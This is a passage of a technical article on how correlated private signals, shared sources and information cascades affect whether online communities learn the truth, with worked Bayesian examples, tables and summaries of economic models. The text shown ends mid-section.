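# How correlated private signals affect whether truth spreads in online communities

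## Learning from others when private signals are independent

Social learning is revising one's beliefs after observing what others say or do. Members of an online community do this constantly, because they see what others post, like and share in addition to what they find out for themselves. Economists have modelled social learning since the early 1990s. Most of their models assume that, given the truth, different people's evidence is independent.

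Suppose a user sees three posts reporting that a popular phone's battery overheats. The posts are three pieces of evidence if each author noticed the problem on their own phone, but only one if all three authors read the same news article. A single reader who already believed the claim may also have liked all three posts in one sitting, so that their like counts rose together for a reason that has little to do with each post's merits.

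### What one signal is worth

The state is the fact to be learned, which here is either A (the battery overheats) or B (it does not). A private signal is evidence about the state that one person receives, such as a news story found outside the platform. It points to either A or B, and its precision, q, is the probability that it points to the true state. Precision is above one half because a signal with a precision of one half would be no more informative than a coin toss.

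The weight of a signal is its likelihood ratio, the probability of seeing it if the state is A divided by the probability of seeing it if the state is B. This ratio is q/(1−q) for a signal that points to A and (1−q)/q for one that points to B. By Bayes' rule, the odds on A after a signal equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio. At q = 0.7, one signal for A turns even odds into odds of 7 to 3. Three independent signals for A multiply the odds by (7/3)³, which turns even odds into about 12.7 to 1, or a probability of 0.927.

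Signals of equal precision on opposite sides cancel. With a signals for A and b for B, the odds in favor of A are (q/(1−q)) raised to the power a − b, so twelve reports against ten give the same odds as two against none. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) use the logarithm of the odds in their survey, *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, which turns the multiplication into addition. Each person adds the log-likelihood ratio of their own signal to the one they have inferred from everybody else.

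The multiplication is valid only under conditional independence, meaning that once the state is known, one person's signal gives no further information about another's. The signals can still be correlated when the state is unknown. Two people who test the same phone, for example, will tend to agree because both results depend on its quality. With even prior odds and q = 0.7, the chance that a second signal points to A, given that the first did, is 0.58 rather than 0.5. If the state is known to be A, the chance is 0.7 whatever the first signal was.

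When the reports may not be independent, the reader has to weigh the second by what it adds to the first. If the second author certainly copied the first, the second report adds nothing and the odds stay at 7 to 3. Suppose instead that the second author is equally likely to have read the same article as the first or an independent one, and the reader cannot tell which. Two agreeing reports then give odds of about 3.05 to 1, compared with 5.44 to 1 for two independent reports. The second report loses most of its value, even though it is independent evidence half the time.

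Online, independence can fail before or after people post. Shared-source correlation arises before, when people's signals come from a common source. A whole group may draw on the same source, or each person's signal may depend on the previous person's, as in models where signals repeat along a queue. Group endorsement happens after, when one user endorses several signals at once on the basis of a single belief. Endorsements can then be correlated even if the signals are independent, so studying them requires a model of the feed itself. A careful reader would correct for shared sources by counting sources and for group endorsement by counting endorsers, but feeds seldom make either count easy.

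### A crowd whose signals are all visible

When everyone can see every signal and the signals are conditionally independent, a large crowd learns the true state. As the crowd grows, the surplus of correct signals over incorrect ones grows roughly in proportion to its size, and the odds on the truth grow exponentially.

A majority vote also works, so people don't need to do the arithmetic. The French mathematician Condorcet stated in 1785 that if voters are independent and each is right with the same probability, above one half, then the probability that the majority is right rises with the (odd) number of voters and tends to one. At a precision of 0.7, a majority of three is right with probability 0.784 and a majority of eleven with probability 0.922. Large groups are reliable even when each voter is only slightly better than a coin flip. At a precision of 0.55, a majority of 101 is right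 with probability of about 0.84 and a majority of 1,001 with probability above 0.999.

The results in this section depend almost entirely on private signals being independent, which requires more than a lack of communication. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* points out that the judgments of people who never communicate can still be correlated because of common causes, such as exposure to the same witness report. A secret ballot stops votes from influencing each other, but it doesn't remove the correlation that the shared report creates. These correlations are usually positive, because one voter being wrong makes it more likely that the shared evidence was misleading and that others are wrong too.

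The standard way to restore independence is to condition on everything voters have in common, not just on the state. Their remaining errors may well then be independent, but the theorem's other assumption, that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, no longer holds in every case. Voters are right more often than not when a witness is honest, but they are probably wrong more often than not when a plausible witness is lying, and in that case a larger crowd makes a mistaken majority more certain. In their encyclopedia entry, Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann conclude that independence and competence are almost never justified together, and that it is untenable to claim that huge groups are infallible in practice. In the extreme case where everyone reads and believes the same article, which is correct with probability q, the majority is also right with probability q, regardless of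 the group's size.

### When only actions are visible

A user who posts a link to a news story shows others the signal, while a user who taps "like" shows only a decision. Two 1992 papers showed how much information can be lost when people see only others' decisions, even if signals are conditionally independent and everyone reasons perfectly.

*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives the simpler illustration. A hundred people choose in turn between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone starts out believing there is a 51 percent chance that A is better. Each person has one private signal, of the same quality as everyone else's, and sees the earlier choices. Ninety-nine signals favour B, but the person whose signal favours A chooses first.

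The first person has a signal for restaurant A and goes there. The second infers that signal from the choice but has a signal for B, so the two cancel. The prior favors A, so the second person also goes to A, and would have done so with either signal. The third therefore learns nothing from the second choice, faces the same problem, and also goes to A. All hundred end up at A, although their combined signals make it practically certain that B is better. Banerjee calls the damage a herd externality. If the second person had followed their own signal, the third would have seen one choice for each restaurant and used their own signal to choose B. The rest would then have gone to B too.

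The terms for this phenomenon come from *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992). An information cascade occurs when people's actions no longer depend on their private signals, and a herd occurs when everyone from some point on takes the same action. The paper's basic example has two equally likely states and signals of equal precision, and it can be solved completely if people who are indifferent follow their own signal.

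The first person acts on their signal, so the action reveals it. If the second person's signal agrees with that action, they take the same action. If it disagrees, the two signals cancel out, and the second person, who is now indifferent, follows their own. Either way, the second action also reveals a signal. If the first two actions differ, the third person is in the same position as the first. If both were A, the third person chooses A whatever their own signal, because even a signal for B leaves net evidence of one signal for A. The third action therefore reveals nothing, and the fourth person is in the same position as the third. This cascade starts as soon as one action has been chosen two more times than the other.

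Only pairs of people matter, then. A pair is right twice with probability q², wrong twice with probability (1−q)², and split otherwise, and after a split the process starts afresh. The probability that the cascade, when it comes, is wrong is therefore

(1−q)² / (q² + (1−q)²).

If each private signal is correct with probability q, the probability of a wrong cascade is 0.155 at q = 0.7 and 0.401 at q = 0.55. Cascades also start quickly, after an average of 2/(q² + (1−q)²) people have acted, which is never more than four.

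| Precision q | Wrong cascade, indifferent people follow own signal | Wrong cascade, indifferent people toss a coin | Average number acting before a cascade (own-signal rule) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.401 | 0.434 | 4.0 |
| 0.60 | 0.308 | 0.368 | 3.8 |
| 0.70 | 0.155 | 0.247 | 3.4 |
| 0.80 | 0.059 | 0.143 | 2.9 |
| 0.90 | 0.012 | 0.060 | 2.4 |

The coin-toss column uses Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch's convention. Its results are worse throughout because a second person who may have tossed a coin gives the third weaker evidence, but two matching actions still start a cascade. The tie-breaking rule matters because ties are common in a model with two signal values. It also matters in Banerjee's restaurant example, where a one-point tilt in the prior settles every tie in favour of A. At q = 0.7, the chance of a wrong herd in that example is 0.244, close to the coin-toss figure.

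In a cascade at q = 0.7, everyone from the third person to the millionth acts correctly with probability 0.845. A million users can therefore be only about as accurate as a majority vote of five people who had not seen each other's choices, which would be right with probability 0.837. A vote of seven would be right with probability 0.874. According to the 2021 survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues, if indifferent people toss a coin, watching others' actions improves accuracy less than half as much as seeing their signals would. If indifferent people follow their own signal instead, the share is 48 percent at q = 0.7 but 88 percent at q = 0.9, so there is most reason for concern when individual evidence is poor.

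People inside a cascade know this, so their confidence in the common action is also 0.845, and a little new evidence is enough to change what they do. If the lead is two signals for A and someone publishes a signal of ordinary precision for B, the net evidence drops to one signal for A. The next person with a private signal for B is then indifferent and follows it, and actions become informative again. A cascade that has lasted for thousands of users is no harder to break than one that has just started. A small difference in information also matters at the start of the queue. If the first person is known to have slightly better information than the rest, the second defers to them and so does everyone after, so the whole crowd acts on one signal. At q = 0.7, this lowers long-run accuracy from 0.845 to barely above 0.7.

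The argument relies on conditional independence when one action leads by two. The third person disregards a contrary private signal because the two matching actions reflect two separate pieces of evidence. If the first two people had read the same article and the third person knew this, the third would count their agreement as one piece of evidence, and a contrary signal from another source would leave the third person indifferent. If the third person did not know, they would join a cascade based on a single article.

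Banerjee's full model relies on independence in a more hidden way. There are infinitely many options, laid out on a line, and just one is correct. Each person receives a signal with probability α, and the signal is right with probability β; a wrong signal lands anywhere on the line. Someone without a signal copies a predecessor, others take the copying for support, and a herd forms. The probability that nobody ever finds the correct option, however large the population, is

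(1−α)(1−β) / (1 − α(1−β)).

If each person has a one-half chance of receiving a signal (α) and each signal has a one-half chance of being right (β), the probability that nobody chooses the right option is one third. It rises to two thirds if α stays at one half but signals are right only one time in five. People who could not see each other's choices would do better in one respect, because somebody in a large enough group would almost certainly choose the right option.

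Banerjee concludes from this that society may gain if the first several people cannot see anyone else's choice. Once two of them pick the same point on the line, everyone afterwards knows that it is correct, because two independent wrong signals never coincide. If the signals came from a shared source, wrong ones would often coincide, and two early users repeating the same false story would look to later users like proof that it is true.

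### Strong signals and the end of wrong herds

A signal of precision 0.7 changes a person's odds by at most a factor of 7/3, and this limit allows a cascade to last. A person's private belief is the belief they would hold based on their signal alone. Private beliefs are bounded if they always stay at least some fixed distance from zero and one, and unbounded if arbitrarily strong signals in both directions occur with positive probability. Lones Smith and Peter Sørensen showed in 2000 that, when everyone sees all earlier actions, people will settle on the correct action if private beliefs are unbounded, but may settle on the wrong one if they are bounded.

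An example shows how unbounded beliefs can correct a mistaken consensus. Let a signal be a number s between 0 and 1, with density 2s if the state is A and 2 − 2s if it is B. Its likelihood ratio is s/(1−s), which can take any positive value. Suppose the state is A, but earlier actions have pushed the public odds to 99 to 1 in favour of B. The next person will choose A only if s is above 0.99, which happens with probability 0.0199 if the state is A and 0.0001 if it is B. A choice of A is therefore 199 times as likely under A, and seeing it shifts observers' odds from 99 to 1 for B to about 2 to 1 for A. If the next person chooses B instead, the odds on B are multiplied by only 1.02.

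A wrong herd cannot survive this forever. If it did, public confidence would settle at some level short of certainty, where each person would still have a fixed chance of dissenting, and that chance would differ between A and B. An endless series of such choices would reveal the true state, which contradicts the assumption that confidence had settled. Mossel, Mueller-Frank and colleagues (2019), in *Social Learning Equilibria*, proved that this conclusion does not require people to act one at a time or in any particular order. If private beliefs are unbounded and signals are conditionally independent, any action on which almost everyone in a large group agrees is the correct one. Their reasoning is that people cannot reach so much agreement without exchanging a great deal of information.

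It is debatable how reassuring this theorem is. In their 2021 survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that no data could distinguish a world with extremely rare, extremely strong signals from one with none, and they treat the choice between them as a matter of modelling convenience. The theorem also concerns the very long run. If overwhelming evidence reaches one user in a million, a wrong herd may persist on a platform until after people have stopped caring about the question.

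### Seeing only some of the others

Users of a platform see only part of what came before. In *Bayesian Learning in Social Networks* (Acemoglu, Dahleh and colleagues, working paper 2008, journal article 2011), each person observes only a subset of predecessors, possibly a random one. Signals remain conditionally independent, and people know whom they are observing.

With unbounded private beliefs, people who see only some of their predecessors still learn the state in the long run, provided that no finite group is excessively influential. A group is excessively influential if infinitely many later arrivals each have a non-vanishing probability of seeing nobody outside it. Seeing only one's immediate predecessor, or one person picked at random from the past, is enough for learning. People also learn when everyone sees the same celebrity, as long as everyone also sees somebody recent. In one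 family of networks, the n-th person sees each predecessor with probability A/(n−1)^C, for positive constants A and C. If C is below one, the expected number of people seen keeps growing and the crowd learns. If C is one or above, the crowd does not learn, because a non-vanishing fraction of arrivals sees nobody, or nobody recent.

With bounded beliefs, learning fails in most natural cases: when people see everyone before them, when they see at most one person, and when they see a fixed number of predecessors drawn at random. Acemoglu and colleagues find one exception, in which the crowd learns even from weak signals. Each person sees nobody with some small probability and otherwise sees the whole history, and that probability shrinks towards zero slowly enough that infinitely many people still act alone (1/n for the n-th person, for example). The isolated people act on their own signals,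 which adds new evidence to the history, and they become rare enough that their mistakes barely affect the crowd's average accuracy. This is a milder version of Banerjee's recommendation, with the isolated people scattered at random along the queue.

Whether it is better for people to see more or fewer of their predecessors turns out to have no general answer. Noguchi, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Information Aggregation and Social Networks*, compare two arrangements of three people with signals of precision 0.9. In the first, persons one and two act without seeing each other, and person three sees both. In the second, person two also sees person one. The extra link makes person three worse off: the chance of a correct choice works out at 0.972 without it and 0.936 with it, since person two sometimes goes along with person one and hides a signal by doing so. (They have indifferent people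 always choose the same action. If indifferent people follow their own signals, the loss first appears at the fifth person, and it is small, 0.985 against 0.991.)

Seeing more of what others do is better, however, when some signals are much stronger than others. A user who breaks with a long run of agreement then shows that they hold strong evidence, but only people who have seen the run can recognize this. Noguchi and colleagues find that dense networks do better as very strong signals become more common and ordinary ones less accurate, and that sparse networks do better in the opposite case.

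### How slowly the crowd learns

Recent work has moved from whether a crowd learns to how many people choose wrongly along the way. In *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning*, Brandl, Huang and Jain (2026) use a criterion from Dinah Rosenberg and Nicolas Vieille, under which learning is efficient if the expected total number of wrong choices is finite. Unbounded beliefs guarantee that the number of wrong choices is finite, but its average over all possible histories can still be infinite because a few histories contain very long wrong herds.

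Whether learning is efficient depends on how often very strong signals occur. Let F(x) be the probability that a private belief in A is below x, and suppose that F(x) behaves like x raised to the power k near zero. Learning is efficient if k is less than one and inefficient otherwise. The densities 2s and 2 − 2s used above give k = 1, so the expected number of mistakes in that example is infinite, even though one dissenter can overturn odds of 99 to 1.

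Brandl and colleagues then ask whether a well-meaning planner could speed up learning by choosing what each person learns about earlier actions. A platform that decides which endorsements to display, and to whom, is in roughly that position. For signals of this class, no disclosure policy makes learning efficient where it was inefficient to begin with. Users who receive precise information about the past make few mistakes but ignore their own signals, so the planner learns nothing from their actions. Without that information, users reveal their signals but make more mistakes. Paying people to go against the crowd can work, but the planner must be ready to offer substantial payments without limit, even if almost nobody ever collects them.

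If people published their private signals, learning would be efficient for any informative signal, even a binary one barely more accurate than a coin toss. No way of displaying only their actions can achieve this. The efficiency result, like Condorcet's, requires the published signals to be independent given the state.

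## Theory: private signals that repeat from one person to the next

The simplest way to drop conditional independence is to keep the queue of the classic cascade model and let each person's signal depend on the previous person's. Awaya and Krishna (2026), in *Social Learning with Correlated Information*, solve this case completely. Their motivation comes from finance, where investors' advisers, newsletters and acquaintances often repeat the same central-bank announcements and market rumours. Users who post in quick succession after reading the same news site are in a similar position. More repetition between signals sometimes makes the crowd do worse, but not always.

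### How the signals repeat

The first person draws a signal of precision q. With probability p, each later person has the same source as the person just before them and so receives the same signal. Otherwise, they have their own source and receive a fresh signal, also of precision q. The signals are conditionally independent if p is zero, and everyone shares a single signal if p is one. Three people in a row share a source with probability p². Everyone knows p, but nobody knows whether their own signal is fresh or repeated.

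Each person's signal has precision q whatever the value of p, because a copied signal is as likely to be right as the original. Awaya and Krishna deliberately keep precision fixed. If it changed with p, a change in the crowd's accuracy could be due to better or worse evidence rather than to the correlation.

Suppose an observer sees two successive signals. If the second differs from the first, it must be fresh, since a repeated signal cannot differ, and it multiplies the odds on its side by the full q/(1−q). If the second agrees with the first, it may be a mere repeat. It then multiplies the odds by only 1/γ, where

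γ = (1 − q + pq) / (q + p(1 − q)).

Awaya and Krishna measure persistence as the probability that a wrong signal is followed by another wrong one, divided by the probability that a correct signal is followed by another correct one. This ratio equals (1−q)/q when signals are independent and approaches one as p approaches one. At q = 0.7, a signal that agrees with the previous one multiplies the odds of the state it supports by 2.33 if p is zero, by 1.5 if p is one third and by only 1.04 if p is 0.9. A signal that disagrees multiplies them by 2.33 in every case, and this asymmetry explains most of the model's surprising results.

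### When people stop using their own signals

Suppose that the prior probability of state A, ρ, lies between one half and q, and that indifferent people choose A. The first person follows their own signal because it outweighs the prior. If that person chooses A, the prior breaks every later tie in favor of A, as in Banerjee's restaurant example, and a herd on A starts at once, at any level of persistence.

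If the first person chooses B, a herd can still form on either A or B. For a while each person acts on their own signal, so the actions reveal the signals. During this phase, an outside observer's belief depends only on the latest action and a running score, which is the number of times B has followed B minus the number of times A has followed A. The observer can ignore the switches because a switch from B to A exactly offsets a switch from A to B. A herd on B starts when the score reaches some number n, and a herd on A starts when it reaches −m. Without interruptions, a herd on B takes n + 1 choices of B from the start, and a herd on A takes an opening B followed by m + 1 choices of A.

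To find m and n, one asks whether a person with a contrary signal would still go along with the run. Write r for (1−ρ)/ρ and χ for q/(1−q). After n + 1 choices of B, a person with a signal for A puts the odds on A at γⁿ/r, and chooses B anyway if this is below one. So n is the smallest whole number for which γⁿ is below r. By the same reasoning, m is the smallest whole number for which γᵐ is at most 1/(rχ). Both numbers rise in steps as persistence rises, and they grow without limit as γ approaches one. The step from n to n + 1 comes at γ = r^(1/n), and the step from m to m + 1 at γ = (1/(rχ))^(1/m). (The paper at one point prints (rχ)^(1/n) for the former, which is a slip, since that number is above one.)

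The observer's belief can therefore take only 2(m + n) + 1 values. Three of them are absorbing, meaning the belief never leaves them: the herd on A that follows an opening A, the herd on A that follows an opening B, and the herd on B. With probability one, the belief eventually reaches one of these three and a herd forms. Awaya and Krishna prove that this equilibrium is unique except for how people break ties. Nobody's payoff depends on what later people do, so each person's best choice can be worked out from the behavior of the people in front, starting with the first person.

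A herd also lasts, though this is less obvious because people far down the queue hold signals that are almost unrelated to the ones that started it. A contrary signal has full force from the start, so it doesn't gain force with distance and eventually lead somebody to break away. If someone's signal differs from the last one that actions revealed, someone since then must have drawn a fresh signal, no matter how many steps have passed.

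### The probability of a wrong herd

Awaya and Krishna's example has a prior of 0.6 and a precision of 0.7. Take independent signals first, which give m = n = 1. A first choice of B puts the odds on A at 0.643. They will end at 3.5 if a herd on A forms and at 0.276 if a herd on B forms. When the state is in fact B, the average of the odds on A across all possible histories stays constant as evidence comes in, so the two end points must average 0.643. This is possible only if the herd on A has a probability of 0.114. The same argument works for any persistence and for either state, and it gives the overall probability of a wrong herd:

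ρ(1−q) × [ r + ( rχγᵐ(1−γⁿ) + γⁿ(χ−γᵐ) ) / ( χ − γᵐ⁺ⁿ ) ].

The term outside the fraction, ρ(1−q)r, is the probability that the state is B and the first signal is wrong. It equals 0.12 in the example. Persistence changes only the rest of the expression, because a first choice of A already determines the outcome.

| Persistence γ | Chance p of sharing the predecessor's source | m | n | Probability of a wrong herd |
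|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.429 (independent) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.220 |
| just below 0.643 | 0.30 | 1 | 1 | 0.255 |
| just above 0.643 | 0.30 | 2 | 1 | 0.247 |
| just below 0.667 | 0.33 | 2 | 1 | 0.252 |
| 0.667 | 0.33 | 2 | 2 | 0.223 |
| 0.959 | 0.90 | 11 | 10 | 0.256 |
| approaching 1 | approaching 1 | no limit | no limit | approaching 0.258 |
| 1 | 1 | – | – | 0.300 |

As signals become more persistent, the probability of a wrong herd rises gradually while m and n stay the same, because a herd forms after the same pattern of choices but those choices contain more repeats and so less evidence. People know about the repeats, however, and at certain levels of persistence a run that used to convince them no longer does. They then need a longer run before they herd, so their actions reveal signals for longer and the probability of a wrong herd drops.

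The drop is abrupt because of the herd externality that Banerjee described. At the threshold, the person deciding whether to follow a contrary signal is indifferent, so they lose nothing by following it, while everyone behind them gains a piece of evidence. A tiny change in p can therefore change the crowd's accuracy noticeably. In the example, the fall at γ = 0.667 almost cancels the harm. When a third of people share their predecessor's source, the herd is wrong with probability 0.223, compared with 0.220 when nobody does.

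There are infinitely many such drops, and they get closer together as γ approaches one. They shrink roughly in proportion to 1/n, which is too slow for their sum to be finite, so the curve's total up-and-down movement is infinite. Even so, in the example the probability of a wrong herd stays between 0.220 and 0.258 at every level of persistence below one. For practical purposes, the curve's flatness is at least as interesting as its jumps, because a crowd in which nine people in ten repeat their predecessor's signal is only about four percentage points more likely to end in a wrong herd than a crowd with no repetition.

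At γ = 1, the probability of a wrong herd jumps to 0.300, the chance that the one shared signal is wrong. With even a slight chance of fresh draws, people wait long enough for some to arrive, and the probability tends to (1−q)(1−q(2ρ−1)), or 0.258, as γ approaches 1. This is a long-run result, and the long run may be far off. The formula leaves out everyone who acts before the herd starts, and their number grows without limit as persistence approaches one. The average number of people who act on their own signals rises from 1.8 under independence to 2.7 when p is one third.

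### When some repetition beats none

Independent signals give the lowest probability of a wrong herd in this example, but not in general. Awaya and Krishna prove that if q is close enough to the prior, some persistence makes a wrong herd less likely than independence does. With the prior still at 0.6 and q lowered to 0.61, the probability of a wrong herd is 0.324 if signals are independent and 0.301 if people share their predecessor's source about one time in twenty.

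This happens because of the third person's choice. Suppose the first two people in the queue chose B and the third has a signal for A. With independent signals, the third person puts the odds on A at 0.96, so they narrowly favour B and choose it, and nobody else learns their signal. A small chance that the second B was only a repeat raises those odds to one, and the third person then follows their own signal. This barely benefits them but helps the people behind them a good deal. The advantage shrinks as signals become more accurate. At q = 0.65 it is down to 0.273 against 0.276, and at q = 0.7 it disappears.

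Repeated signals contain no more information than independent ones, because anyone with a set of independent signals could produce a set of repeated ones by discarding some and copying others. If people saw each other's signals, they would therefore have no reason to prefer repetition. They would also eventually learn the state at any persistence below one, because new signals would keep arriving. Repetition can help only because people see each other's actions rather than signals, and a little doubt about the early actions keeps later ones informative.

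Repeated signals sometimes help, but less precise signals never do in the setting studied by Sato and Shimizu (2025). In *Value of Information in Social Learning*, they show that with independent signals, two possible signal values and two actions, a more informative signal never makes anyone in the queue worse off, ties aside.

The benefit of correlation also depends on people otherwise ignoring useful signals. In another of Sato and Shimizu's examples, a signal either proves what the state is or carries no information, and acting is worthwhile only for someone who has proof that the state is favorable. If each signal is uninformative with probability one half and the signals are independent, the fifth person acts in the favorable state with probability 0.97, because one conclusive signal among the first five is enough. If all five people share one signal, the probability is 0.5. Nobody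 disregards a conclusive signal in either case, so correlation has no premature herd to delay, and sharing a signal makes everyone after the first person worse off.

### Less similar actions, and contrarians

Before a herd forms, more similar signals can make behavior less similar. When persistence passes a threshold at which m or n rises, people keep acting on their own noisy signals for longer, and two successive people become more likely to act differently. This change in behavior is sudden, even though the signals become more alike only gradually. In the example with q = 0.7, the probability that the fourth person acts differently from the third jumps from 0.040 to 0.070 at γ = 0.667, compared with 0.044 when signals are independent.

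This matters to Awaya and Krishna because similar behavior can itself be dangerous, as when all banks hold the same assets. Their earlier paper *Commonality of information and commonality of beliefs* (Awaya and Krishna, 2025) reaches a related conclusion. When a group repeatedly receives private signals, conditionally independent signals may, in the long run, bring beliefs closer to being common to the group than correlated signals do.

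Persistence also changes what an outsider can infer from a dissenter. With independent signals and the prior and precision of the example, two opening choices of B put the odds on B at 3.6 to 1 and nobody deviates afterwards, so a person who chooses A after ten choices of B looks irrational. At p = 0.9, however, ten choices of B in a row put the odds on B at only 2.3 to 1, and a single signal for A is enough to make A more likely. Awaya and Krishna prove more generally that any finite sequence of actions that opens with B can occur in equilibrium if persistence is high enough. It is therefore risky to infer herding, or independent thinking, from a record of choices alone, because the same sequence can come from rational people with repeated signals or from careless people with independent ones.

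### Correlation that causes herding

An older model, *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990), links correlation to herding very differently, through managers' concern for their reputations in the labor market. Because of this concern, managers may copy each other's investments and ignore valuable private information. Some managers are smart and receive informative signals, others receive noise, and none knows which kind they are. Smart managers' signals are correlated because they reflect the same facts, while the noise is independent.

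Two managers decide in turn whether to invest. Suppose that half of all managers are smart, that smart managers always receive the same signal, and that the states are equally likely. If the second manager openly contradicts the first, they cannot both be smart, and the chance that the second is smart falls to one third. If the second copies the first whatever the signal, that chance stays at one half. Agreeing makes the second manager look better, and if the investment fails the two can share the blame. Scharfstein and Stein argued that managers herd in this way only if smart managers' signals are correlated. If those signals were independent given the state, the second manager would be indifferent between following their own signal and copying the first.

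Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, show that this claim is too strong because the indifference depends on a coincidence. In the symmetric version of the model, it holds only if the prior is exactly one half. If the prior leans even slightly towards a good investment and the first manager has invested, a second manager with a bad signal still thinks the investment is probably good. Recommending it gives the second manager a better chance of looking right, so the second manager imitates the first even if their signals are uncorrelated. In a long enough line of such managers with independent signals, herding is certain from any prior.

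In their analysis, correlation strengthens the tendency but is essential only in narrower cases. One is when the managers' projects are unrelated, so the first decision gives no information about the second project. Another is when managers already know a fair amount about their own ability.

Correlation can have opposite effects in the two models because it works in different ways. Scharfstein and Stein's managers gain from agreeing, and correlation makes agreement look better to the people judging them. In Awaya and Krishna's model, agents gain only from being right, and correlation makes other people's agreement less convincing. Users who post to win approval may be closer to the managers, while those who want to know whether a phone's battery overheats are closer to the agents.

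### What the model assumes

Awaya and Krishna's results rely on people knowing p and reasoning correctly about it. If people took repeated signals for independent ones, they would stop using their own signals after the same short runs at every level of persistence, so m and n would stay at one. In the example, the formula then gives a probability of a wrong herd of 0.259 instead of 0.223 when p is one third, and 0.296 instead of 0.256 when p is 0.9. When p is 0.9, the crowd would be barely more reliable than its first member. Nearly all of the resilience in the table comes from people discounting repeats, and experiments are needed to test whether real people do so.

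The setting is also narrow in other ways. It has only two states. Chen (2026), in *Herding with Multiple States*, shows that having three or more changes even the independent-signal model, because the prior alone can then determine whether a crowd learns or herds. The state also never changes. Awaya and Krishna note that any herd is temporary in a model by Moscarini, Ottaviani and Smith where the state does change. They also cite work by Wu in which two queues face related questions and can watch each other, and the additional information can make a wrong herd more likely.

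The most important restriction for online communities is that the model has a single queue and no feed. Everyone sees every earlier action in order, and a source can pass only from one person to the next. The order is informative because a signal that differs from the one before it must be a separate draw. Signals that arrive as A, B, A therefore involve three draws, while A, A, B may involve only two. A user who sees the three posts in a ranked feed cannot tell these cases apart.

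## Theory: groups whose members draw on the same source

Online, a single article can reach thousands of people at once, rather than passing along a queue as in Awaya and Krishna's model. Users who have never seen each other's posts may all repeat it. The community then divides into groups that each have their own source, and the number of people on one side of a question may be only weakly related to how much evidence they have.

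### How many independent reports a crowd contains

Suppose n people each report an estimate of some quantity, all equally accurate, and a reader takes the average. If their errors are independent, the variance of the average is 1/n times the variance of one report. If every two errors have correlation c, the errors no longer cancel as well, and the variance is (1 + (n−1)c)/n times that of one report. The average is then as accurate as the average of

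n / (1 + (n−1)c)

independent reports. Ten reports with c = 0.5 count as about 1.8. Collecting more of them barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/c. A million reports count as two if c is 0.5, and as ten if c is 0.1.

The correlation in this formula is the correlation between signals once the state is fixed. If everyone in a group repeats the same signal and the groups are independent, the effective number of reports is n² divided by the sum of the squared group sizes. Five groups count as five reports if they are the same size and as fewer if they are not, because the average then gives too much weight to the largest group's source.

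A majority vote can do worse than the effective number suggests. Take 101 people whose signals each have a precision of 0.6:

| Where the 101 people get their signals | Effective number of reports | Probability that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| Each has their own | 101 | 0.98 |
| Five groups of about 20 share one each | 5.0 | 0.68 |
| One group of 41 and four of 15 | 4.0 | 0.64 |
| One group of 53 and four of 12 | 3.0 | 0.60 |

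When the five groups have about 20 members each, any three outvote the other two, so a head count gives the same result as one vote per group. A group of 41 wins if even one other group votes with it, and loses only if all four smaller groups vote against it. A group of 53 decides the vote however the other 48 people vote. The effective number is still three in that case, but the vote is only as accurate as that one group, whereas a majority of three independent people would be right with probability 0.65.

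Someone who knew the groups could restore accuracy to 0.68 by giving each group one vote. Even then, accuracy could not return to 0.98, because the community has only five signals.

### When majorities remain reliable

Condorcet's theorem needs independent votes, and several later theorems replace independence with a limit on how strongly votes may be correlated. According to *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026), Ladha showed in 1992 that a majority still outperforms its average member under certain conditions on average competence and overall dependence. One can derive a condition of this kind from the variance formula and a one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity falls far below its mean. In a large crowd, the majority is more reliable than a single member whenever c is below

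((q − ½)/q)².

This threshold is 0.028 at q = 0.6 and 0.082 at q = 0.7. A value of c below the threshold is sufficient for the majority to do better than one person, but not necessary. In the example with five equal groups, c is about 0.19, far above the threshold, and the majority still does better.

A model with an opinion leader shows that the threshold nevertheless can't be raised for crowds in general. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) describes such models as a standard way to represent dependent votes and translates them into covariances and correlations. In a simple version, each follower copies the leader with probability π and otherwise follows an independent signal. If everyone, including the leader, has precision q, the correlation between two followers is π².

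Let q be 0.6 again. When the leader is wrong, a follower is right with probability 0.6(1 − π), which is below one half when π exceeds 1/6. The majority of a large crowd is then right only when the leader is right, or 60 percent of the time, the same as one person. At π = 1/6 the correlation is 0.028, exactly the threshold above. The effective number of reports can be as high as 36 there, even though any larger π reduces the majority's accuracy to that of one person.

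Patterns of dependence with the same pairwise correlations can also produce very different majority accuracies, as *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* notes. For example, if three voters have q = 0.6 and any two of them are independent given the state, but the three together need not be, the majority can be right with any probability from 0.52 to 0.84, compared with 0.65 under full independence. In the worst case, all three are right 28 percent of the time, exactly two are right 24 percent of the time and exactly one is right 48 percent of the time. Correct majorities are then often unanimous, while wrong ones always win by a single vote.

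In a 1993 paper, Ladha modelled dependence between votes through an informational factor that all voters share. The majority of a large group is right only when that factor leaves each voter more likely to be right than wrong. Suppose press coverage is good on half of all questions and misleading on the other half, and users are right with probability 0.9 when it is good and 0.3 when it is misleading. Each user is right 60 percent of the time, but the majority of a large group is right only 50 percent of the time. If coverage is instead good on four questions in five, and the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.2, each user is still right 60 percent of the time, but the majority is right 80 percent of the time. A large community's accuracy therefore depends more on how often its shared sources mislead it than on how accurate its members are on average.

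*On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) points out that extra voters add little if the average correlation is high. With g equal groups, c is roughly 1/g in a large community, however many people join. New users make the majority more accurate only if they bring new sources. Negative correlation helps the majority, because one person's mistake then tends to coincide with someone else's correct answer. Ladha found that negative dependence between groups can raise the majority's accuracy even if some voters are poorly informed.

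### Shared predecessors that a reader cannot see

People who have read the same earlier posts can hold correlated opinions even if their private signals are independent. *Aggregative Efficiency of Bayesian Learning in Networks* (Dasaratha and He, 2019) measures how much information is lost as a result. The model has two states and independent, normally distributed signals. Each person's action fully reveals their belief, so the herds described in earlier sections cannot form. Everyone is rational and knows who has read whom.

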